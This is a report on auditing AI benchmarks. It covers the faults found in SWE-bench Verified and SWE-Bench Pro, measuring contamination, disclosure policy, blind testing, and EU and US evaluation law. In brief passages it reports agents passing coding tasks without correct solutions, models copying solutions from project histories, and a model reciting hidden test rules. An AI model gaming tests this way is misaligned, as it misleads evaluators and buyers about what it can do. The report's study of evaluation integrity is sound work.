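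An auditor rerunning a published result should first use the original settings, then change them one at a time. In an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 described in the Korean summary, changing the harness lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agent had more time for each task. An auditor who had changed the harness and the time limit together might have blamed the wrong one, or accused the developer of inventing its score.

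The published corrections should list each faulty item, the reason it was judged faulty and what the maintainers did about it. Old results then need to be rescored or labelled, as they do after any change of grader. An audit also goes out of date. OSWorld's tasks may all have worked at release, but 13 later broke without any change to the benchmark itself.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

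SWE-bench Verified came out of an unusually careful audit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that many tasks in the original SWE-bench were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to programming skill. In one task, the tests required a warning whose exact wording the project's contributors had settled in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI was using the benchmark to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so scores that were too low were a safety problem.

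The company recruited 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task for vague instructions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. A serious complaint from any of the three was enough to exclude a task. The developers found vague instructions in 38.3% of tasks and potentially unfair tests in 61.1%, and the review excluded 68.3% overall.

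That left about 540 tasks, from which OpenAI chose 500. It released them in August 2024, along with the instructions given to the developers and all their ratings. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed many impossible ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably trained on material from the benchmark, because the tasks came from public code.

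By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, such as the function name `get_annotation`. Another 26 had tests for whole features that the instructions had left out, and seven had other faults.

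The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were more likely to have unfair tests because they were ones o3 had failed. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and the audit did not review 362 others. If those 362 were all sound and the 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely above the best models' scores.

An audit that looks only at failures also biases scores upward. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks and fails all 82 faulty ones. Removing the faulty tasks raises its score from 80% to 95.7%, while any undeserved passes still count. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct solution. They also report that inadequate tests had led to errors in 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

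OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter and the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some solutions or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

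This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. On 23 February 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still offers results on 484 of the tasks, under the label "Flawed".

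### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and put the total at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

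A model should not be able to score 80.3% on a benchmark if 30% of the tasks are impossible. The top score amounts to about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents classed about 30 of the broken tasks as too easy because their tests check too little of the requested feature. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault, or at least 36 by the engineers' figures.

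The reviewers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The share of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because nobody carefully reviewed the 445 tasks that the first filter passed. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. That would avoid the mismatch between old bug reports and the tests that came with their fixes, but the new tasks will also need auditing.

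### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra draws a rule from this history: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." He wants the trail to accompany the score wherever it appears, including in a sales presentation. An engineering director who reads that a model scored 70% should also learn that some of the tests had unstated requirements.

The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, the hidden details its tests require, the precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would give separate scores for that part and the rest. A trail for SWE-bench Verified might begin like this.

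| Entry | What OpenAI has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Ratings for 1,699 tasks in 2024; overall findings for 138 tasks in 2026 | The verdict on each of the 138 tasks |
| Hidden requirements | A few examples | A full list |
| Leaks | Examples from three models | The number of tasks each model could reproduce |
| Score on a cleaner subset | None | Scores without the 82 faulty tasks |

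Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions in 2026 but not the label for each task in either benchmark, so outsiders can't calculate the score in the last row or check whether they agree with the engineers. OpenAI was more open in 2024, when it released everything. It also has less reason to be secretive about a benchmark it has told everyone to stop using.

He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. At the launch of GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing its contents or how anyone had checked them. A company could keep the items private and still publish most of an audit trail. Readers would then have to trust the audit, so it would matter a lot who carried it out.

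### What makes a good auditor?

OpenAI's audits have been valuable, but OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. It announced the SWE-Bench Pro findings around the time it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that it distorted the findings, and it had to admit that its own advice had been wrong. But even an honest company can bias an audit through its choice of sample. By selecting tasks that o3 failed, OpenAI was more likely to find faults that hurt its own model than faults that hurt Anthropic's or Google's. An independent auditor could select failures from several developers' models and add a random sample of passes.

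The most detailed recent proposal for independent auditors is about AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from more demand for audits. Still, most of the proposed safeguards would also suit benchmark audits.

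**Independence and payment.** Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to the usual practice of having the audited company pay. Benchmark creators often have little money for audits, while the model developers who could easily pay have a stake in the ranking. A common fund would help, provided contributors could not choose the auditor or block publication.

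The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the items. Truong and colleagues had two licensed medical professionals review the medical questions and a native speaker review the Thai exam. For chemistry, econometrics and several other subjects, the reviewers relied on public resources such as Wikipedia. That may be enough to catch a wrong date, but is less reassuring for a difficult calculation. An original AIR-Bench author reviewed the items in that safety benchmark. An author knows what each question was supposed to test, but may be slow to notice when it fails to do so. Pairing the author with an outsider would have made better use of that knowledge.

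A benchmark auditor needs the items, the reference answers, the grader and the models' replies. Checking thoroughly for contamination also requires information about training data, which only developers have. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusions depend on the company's word. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A benchmark audit could carry a similar label, because "no contamination found" is much weaker evidence if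 the auditor only queried the model than if the auditor searched its training data.

### Who checks the checkers?

If benchmarks need auditors because their creators make mistakes, the auditors presumably need checking too, as do the people who check them, and so on. No final checker is perfect, but there are several ways to keep the chain of checkers short.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The final check would then be political, since voters and courts can hold a government to account. This much oversight seems excessive for an ordinary academic benchmark, but it could make sense for tests that determine whether a company may release a dangerous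 model.

Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, a testing laboratory has to show that it is impartial and competent to perform particular tests. An accreditation body sends experts to assess the laboratory, and accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another. Accreditation covers only the tests on a laboratory's list, so being accredited to test drinking water is not evidence that it can test steel. A benchmark auditor could likewise be accredited for mathematics questions but not for medical ones.

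Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples and compares their results with a reference value. This would work well for benchmark auditors. Suppose an organiser secretly plants 20 faults in a benchmark, and the auditor finds 15 of them along with 45 genuine ones. If the genuine faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the auditor catches about 75% of them, so the benchmark had about 60 genuine faults and the auditor missed about 15. Genuine faults may be subtler than planted ones, so the number missed could well be higher.

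An audit trail also reduces the need for further auditors, because any competent reader can repeat the check. Many faults that are hard to find are easy to confirm. Readers don't have to trust Zhu and colleagues about τ-bench, because they can run an agent that does nothing and look at its score. They can also submit "$7.00" to a grader that is reported to reject it.

This works less well when a fault is a matter of judgement. Whether a bug report gives a programmer enough information is often debatable, and OpenAI's engineers judged 49 more tasks to be broken than its agent-assisted review did. In these cases, auditors should publish each reviewer's verdict and reasons, and give the benchmark's creators a chance to reply before the verdict becomes final. Readers who disagree could then recalculate the scores with the disputed tasks included.

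## How much of a test can be made public?

When more people read a test's items, they are likely to find more faults. But if a test is published, future models may train on its answers, and some tests contain information that could help people build weapons. The AAIMES Network's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, but also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination.

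### What can happen to published items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. If the model went on to write out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the reference answers, they counted those questions as leaked. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typing error in one of them, and 80% of the questions in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%, respectively.

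The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K its score fell from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the questions had not leaked, so it must have answered about 86% of those correctly (17.2 ÷ 19.9). Only a test on new questions could show whether ERNIE gained little from the leaked answers or had also seen questions that it didn't recite.

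Hiding part of a test from a model during an evaluation doesn't keep that part out of the training data. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, the agent can't see the tests that grade its work. According to an earlier report cited in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 nevertheless stated rules found only in those tests in 23% of its attempts. When a task was edited to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule.

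### Openness by default

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post for the AAIMES Network recommends openness unless there is a good reason to withhold something. It gives three reasons: the dataset contains dangerous information, the results would show people how to get around a model's safeguards, or publication would risk contamination. The level of detail it recommends depends on the audience. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes a similar tiered approach for biological tests.

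| Audience | Canadian institute | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the results without making misuse easier | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and a redacted example |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | More sensitive information, under suitable controls | Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and analysis |
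| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses to fix | Weaknesses of particular models and private datasets, which some government agencies may also see |

The Canadian institute would publish a detail unless there is a reason not to, while the Forum would share it more widely only with high confidence that this is safe. The difference matters for borderline details, such as the techniques testers used to get the best performance out of a model. The Forum would keep these among trusted bodies, although it acknowledges that many experts would publish them.

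The Forum also reports an argument that companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems right, because such a result is less useful to a malicious reader and the public has more reason to want it checked.

When evaluators withhold a dangerous dataset, the Canadian institute wants them to describe how its creators made and checked it, and to provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples, which are invented items that resemble the real ones. For 300 withheld chemistry questions, the description might give the broad topics, the answer format, the date, the writers' qualifications and how often two reviewers agreed on the answer. A synthetic example could mislead readers if it were much easier than the real questions, so the evaluators should also say how its difficulty compares.

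### Disclosing procedures instead of items

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that disclosure should cover a benchmark's procedures but not the items still used for scoring. In their view, a company that relies on a benchmark to show regulatory compliance should disclose the range of item difficulty, any checks for contamination, the credentials and pay of the people who wrote the hardest items, and the date of the last substantial update. They also think the public should know who governs the benchmark and when its maintainers retire items that have become too easy.

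Their argument rests on a mathematical model in which an item's power to tell models apart is:

Power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the item's difficulty matches the capability of the best current models. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and rises as developers or their models become familiar with the item. An item with an exposure of 0.6 has 40% of the power it would have if nobody had seen it. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of its items' power. It declines each year as models improve and items become exposed, and rises when the maintainers add new items.

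In this model, publishing items always lowers validity and publishing procedures always raises it. Both results follow directly from the assumptions that publishing items increases exposure and that publishing procedures increases accountability, which leads to better new items. The equations have no term for outsiders who read the items and report faults. With such a term, publishing items could raise or lower validity, depending on how many faults people found and how quickly AI models learned the answers. The model is therefore a clear statement of the case for protecting live items, but not evidence for it.

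Esposito and Zhang also report that professionals on the platform micro1 earned more than in their main jobs, and that this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports their claim that hard items are expensive to replace once they leak, though micro1 supplies such experts and would benefit if benchmark creators hired more of them.

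### Reporting on dangerous tests

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before setting out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under these criteria, a developer's report should explain which threat a test relates to, how many items it has, how the graders work, how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how human experts compare with the model.

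The report should also include at least one example item with an answer. The developer can black out the sensitive parts, but for full credit it must say whether the example is representative. It can leave out other sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full credit if the report describes it fully.

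Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to design the standard. Their paper *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports contained an example question. Anthropic gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one of the 33 in redacted form would have exposed at most 3% of the test.

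Describing the procedure can also reveal a problem without exposing any items. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose a single correct answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, used a harder format in which models had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used but had not said that an easier format might hide an improvement.

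### What a 12-point gap means

Many benchmarks combine a public set of items with a private one, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a model answers 90% of 400 public items correctly but only 78% of 100 held-out ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100) = 0.044

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points, so the 95% range for the gap is about 3 to 21 points. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap, but the true gap could be slight or very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out set. Splitting the 500 items equally between the public and held-out sets would narrow the range to about 6 to 18 points if the scores stayed the same, but outsiders would have 150 fewer items to inspect. The Canadian institute describes how much to withhold as an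 open question.

Contamination is only one possible cause of the gap. The held-out items might be harder or cover different subjects, or their answer key might contain more errors because fewer people have checked it. The developer might have used the public items to choose its prompt without training on them. If the creators had assigned items to the two sets at random before publishing any, differences in difficulty and subject would arise only by chance, which the range already allows for. Many creators instead write the held-out items later, when they may have different writers or want a harder test.

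Testers can also run an older model whose training ended before the public items appeared. If that model has a gap of 7 points, contamination can't have caused it, which leaves only about 5 points of the newer model's 12-point gap to explain.

An experiment in *CoEval* (2026) made a similar comparison by training a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then testing it on those and on 100 new ones. It scored 100% on the memorised questions and 74% on the new ones, a gap of 26 points. Without this training, gpt-4o-mini scored 62.5% and 53%, a gap of about 10 points. The researchers attribute the remaining 16 points to memorisation. But they also say that models have probably trained on the dataset the public questions came from. gpt-4o-mini may therefore have seen some of them too, so its 10-point gap may not be due only to a difference in difficulty.

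Finding no gap between scores on published and held-out items doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either. The Canadian institute warns that developers can use published items to generate many similar ones for training. This could raise scores on the held-out items too.

*GIM* (2026) compared ability estimates from the public and private parts of a benchmark for 47 model configurations and found them almost identical (correlation of about 0.97). No model stood out as doing better on the public part. This is good evidence against any one model having an advantage, but if all of them had benefited equally, the public items might just have looked easier.

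### Canaries, new items and blind tests

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in every copy of its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Testers can also check a finished model for traces of the canary, as tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026) explains, by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to random codes of the same length. If the model had never seen the canary, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of it assigning the canary a higher probability than all of 999 random codes.

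This can catch accidental contamination, but a developer who wanted to cheat could delete the code and keep the questions. A forum post that copies a question without the code would also go undetected. A positive result shows only that the model was trained on the code, which may have appeared in an article about canaries.

Another defence is to keep replacing the items. The questions and answers in Financial Touchstone, a test based on companies' annual reports, stayed off the public web until its formal release. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used it to test 20 models and compared models with different training cut-off dates in case some material had leaked. But this protection ends when the test is published. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, instead keeps the whole test set private and publishes only examples that don't count towards the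 score.

Altering old items can be cheaper than writing new ones. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. In tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 84% on the original tasks and 68% on the altered ones. The model may have scored lower partly because it had memorised solutions to the original tasks and partly because the altered tasks are harder.

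In blind testing, a third party holds the items and runs the test, and the developer sees only the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a blind testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It invites organisations to supply datasets that nobody else can access, and developers to submit models for testing on them (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to run hundreds of tests.

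NIST's AITE programme has three tests so far, all of which require models to interpret images. The *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. For each test, NIST publishes a plan and the scoring measure but not the data. This is close to what Esposito and Zhang recommend, although it is too early to judge the results. The programme started with a single example model, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on other data.

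Blind testing also has practical limits. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. A developer also knows what is in any dataset it supplied, so it should not be ranked on that data.

### What outsiders miss

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a problem in an old reasoning test that would have been very hard to spot if the test had been secret. A typical item in bAbI Task 15 states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The paper groups 1,000 items by which models tended to get them right. The items fall into three groups that almost perfectly match the answers: always "sheep" in one, nearly always "wolf" in another, and nearly always "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The test was supposed to measure deduction,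 but its scores depended partly on which animals a model tended to name.

Publishing only each model's marks on numbered items would have been a partial solution. Outsiders could have found the three groups without reading a question, but they would have needed the answers to understand the groups. If a test is secret, they could report the pattern to somebody with access. Publishing the marks still has a drawback, because a developer can use them to work out which kinds of item its model fails.

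The researchers argue that openness doesn't necessarily make contamination worse. If developers know which items a benchmark contains, they can remove those items from their training data, and outsiders can check whether they did. This helps with honest developers, but the ERNIE results suggest that not every developer filters its data thoroughly. The researchers also accept held-out items, access limited to verified users, and release after a fixed delay, so their position is closer to Esposito and Zhang's than it first appears.

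### Can a trusted auditor do the job instead?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that outsiders don't need to see the questions if an independent auditor does. The auditor could check the answer key, look for cultural bias and publish the findings without the questions. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, says it publishes its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects its reports when it finds errors. Such a policy makes it harder for a company to quote an audit selectively.

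The weakness of this reply is that careful reviewers miss things, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. MMLU-Pro also went through expert review, but some of its items still fail to separate strong models from weak ones, which may mean those items are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

Suppose an auditor misses 15 faulty items. If the test were public and 30 users each had a 5% chance of noticing each faulty item, together they would find about 79% of them (1 − 0.95³⁰), leaving about three. Those users may also speak languages or know subjects that the auditor doesn't, which helps particularly in finding bias.

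An auditor is therefore a useful but weaker substitute for public scrutiny. For ordinary tests, the creators can reduce the difference by publishing items as they retire them. With 500 private items, they might replace 100 chosen at random each year and publish the old ones with every model's replies. Outsiders could then estimate what share of all the items had been faulty and compare that with the auditor's report. The choice has to be random because retiring the worst items first would make the rest look worse than they are. The creators would also have to pay for 100 new items a year.

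Some chemical and biological items will never be safe to publish, so the public can't check the audit later. But two auditors working separately could estimate how many faults they had both missed. If each found 20 faults and 10 were the same, each would have caught half of what the other found. That suggests about 40 faults in total, including about 10 that neither found. The real number would probably be higher, because faults that one auditor spots easily tend to be easy for the other to spot too.

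## What do laws and official guidance require of evaluations?

A benchmark's creators can mostly decide whether to publish its items or invite an auditor. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois impose duties on the companies that develop or sell AI, so someone who only builds a public benchmark has hardly any legal duty to document it. Official guidance mostly advises the people who run tests.

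The law can still affect benchmarks indirectly. A company that has to show its system is accurate needs a test it can defend, and may have to ask the test's creators for information they never published.

### The EU AI Act: duties for the company that uses the test

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit and education. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and their providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify a test or a minimum score. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but places no duty on the people who develop them.

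Article 10 does more to improve the quality of tests, although it doesn't mention benchmarks. It requires testing data, like training data, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

Suppose a company tests its software for ranking job applicants on a public benchmark of American CVs before selling it in Germany. If the company relies on that benchmark to confirm the system's performance, the items are testing data under the Act, and the company would have to explain why American CVs are relevant to German applicants. The benchmark's creators would have no obligations to the company under the Act, even if the answer key contained many mistakes.

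The provider's technical file must also describe the test procedures, the metrics and the main characteristics of the test data, and include dated and signed test reports. A benchmark card and a run record would together contain much the same information.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses, so a company should check the current consolidated text for its date. One reason for the proposal was that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give companies a recognised way to show compliance. Without these standards, a provider has to make its own case that a test is good enough.

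### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Article 51 classifies models with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, and Article 55 places stricter duties on their providers. Benchmarks are one way to assess those capabilities, but the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A bad benchmark therefore matters most for a model below that threshold, or when a provider argues that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

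Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what providers of general-purpose AI models must document. For models with systemic risk, this includes the evaluation strategy and results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. Regulators can ask to see the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, so even complete documentation may not help a buyer compare two models.

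Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers have to show that their evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. This requirement appears in Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guide.

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions of the test. The original CORE-Bench result lacked internal validity because the grader rejected correct answers. An evaluation has external validity if its result also holds outside the test. Success at diagnosing patients from notes written with hindsight may be weak evidence of success at diagnosing them on arrival, even if the grader is accurate. An evaluation is reproducible if somebody who repeats it in the same way gets a consistent result. Repeating it in the same way is hard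 if nobody recorded the temperature or the harness.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, while others must do so another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but remained subject to the Act.

A signatory can't establish internal validity just by citing a well-known benchmark. It needs evidence that the answer key is correct and the grader works, and the benchmark's creators may not have that evidence. If enough developers asked for it, creators would have a reason to provide it. Developers could also rely more on their own private tests, which outsiders would find harder to check.

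### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part.

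SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and doesn't require an independent audit. A developer could satisfy the law by summarizing a weak evaluation, as long as the summary wasn't misleading. Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

However, the law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, and to explain in them how they take account of national and international standards. Voluntary guidance can therefore become binding on a developer that promises to follow it. If a developer promised in its framework to report a confidence interval for every risk evaluation, leaving the intervals out could break the law.

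New York's legislature came closer to regulating the test itself when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so the original wording may not match the duties that begin in January 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

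Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much this improves evaluations will depend on whether the auditors examine the tests as well as the developers' scores.

### NIST's draft advice for evaluators

NIST, the US standards institute, has written guidance on benchmarks. In January 2026 it published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, including developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. Adoption is voluntary. The international network's guide, finished in July, still linked to the January draft.

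NIST's draft divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It asks evaluators to begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They should also record whether a benchmark measures their goal directly or only something related to it. If a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes, for example, a medical licensing exam would be a proxy. This is harder to judge when a benchmark's creators never defined what it measures.

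For the second stage, the draft recommends making results comparable between models, matching the test to real use, and controlling costs. These aims can conflict. Internet access makes a test of a research assistant more realistic, but it lets the model look up the answers. According to Smith, the draft treats the decision about access as especially important.

The draft's reporting advice recommends standard errors or confidence intervals, and claims that go no further than the evidence. For example, an evaluator would make the qualified claim that "the model answered 83% of these questions correctly, with one attempt each and no internet access" rather than claim that "the model reasons like a graduate student." The draft also suggests considering item-level results alongside averages, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results and transcripts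 would both help readers find out why a model got its score.

### Accuracy without reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises this structure but argues that the draft concentrates too much on capability. The researchers want evaluators to measure reliability too, which they divide into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
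- robustness to changes such as a reworded request or a failed connection
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, which includes how much harm its failures cause

Suppose two agents each score 70% on 100 customer-service tasks. The first always completes the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance of completing each task on any attempt. If both attempt every task five times, the first will complete 70 tasks on all five attempts, but the second will complete only about 17 that consistently (100 × 0.7⁵). A company could send the 30 tasks the first agent fails to its staff. It couldn't do that with the second agent, because nobody would know in advance which attempts would fail.

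The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary and used only a few benchmarks, so the gap between accuracy gains and reliability gains could differ for other tasks or current models. The case for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on a large gap.

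They also found that faulty grading can especially distort measures of predictability. An agent that reports 90% confidence in each answer and gets 90 of 100 right has judged its own accuracy correctly. If the grader wrongly rejects ten of the correct answers, the agent appears to be right only 80% of the time and therefore overconfident. When the researchers removed known grading errors from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

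The comment proposes that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement and suggests five per task. This would make an evaluation about five times as expensive, a serious objection for agent benchmarks that already cost thousands of dollars per model. An evaluator could instead repeat only a random sample of tasks. This would give a rougher estimate of consistency but at least show whether an agent was more like the first or the second in the example.

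### Missing civil rights tests

NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of 18 organisations including the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects instead that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. An evaluation could follow every technical recommendation and still miss the most important harm if its objective didn't include that harm.

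NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. One way to check for disparate treatment is to give a model two requests that differ only in the buyer's race and compare the neighbourhoods it suggests. A test for disparate impact checks whether a seemingly neutral rule produces unequal outcomes. For example, a model might never mention race but recommend houses by postcode in a way that reproduces old patterns of segregation.

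In its letter, the coalition also asks NIST to put resources into better public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and other fields where a biased system can do serious harm. It wants these to test for patterns such as redlining (denying loans to people in particular neighbourhoods, often because of race) and to assess results separately for each protected group. The coalition warns that a system may do well on existing benchmarks only because they don't cover the full range of discrimination.

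The coalition wants evaluators who choose an existing benchmark to document whether it can detect differences between protected groups in the sector where the system will be used. A general test of reading comprehension usually could not, and saying so would make it harder for a company to present a good score as evidence of fair treatment.

In its own evaluation, NFHA scored replies automatically, but manual checks of the raw data found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. NFHA also worried that the company behind its judge model might withdraw the model and break the evaluation, so it recommends planning for a replacement. An evaluator who switches judges should have both score the same replies, since otherwise a change of judge could look like a change in the model being tested.

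The letter repeatedly asks NIST to "require" things, but voluntary guidance can't require anything. Adding discrimination tests to NIST's recommendations would be worthwhile, but only a law, a regulator's rule or a contract could make them compulsory. For example, a housing authority could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier had run the tests.

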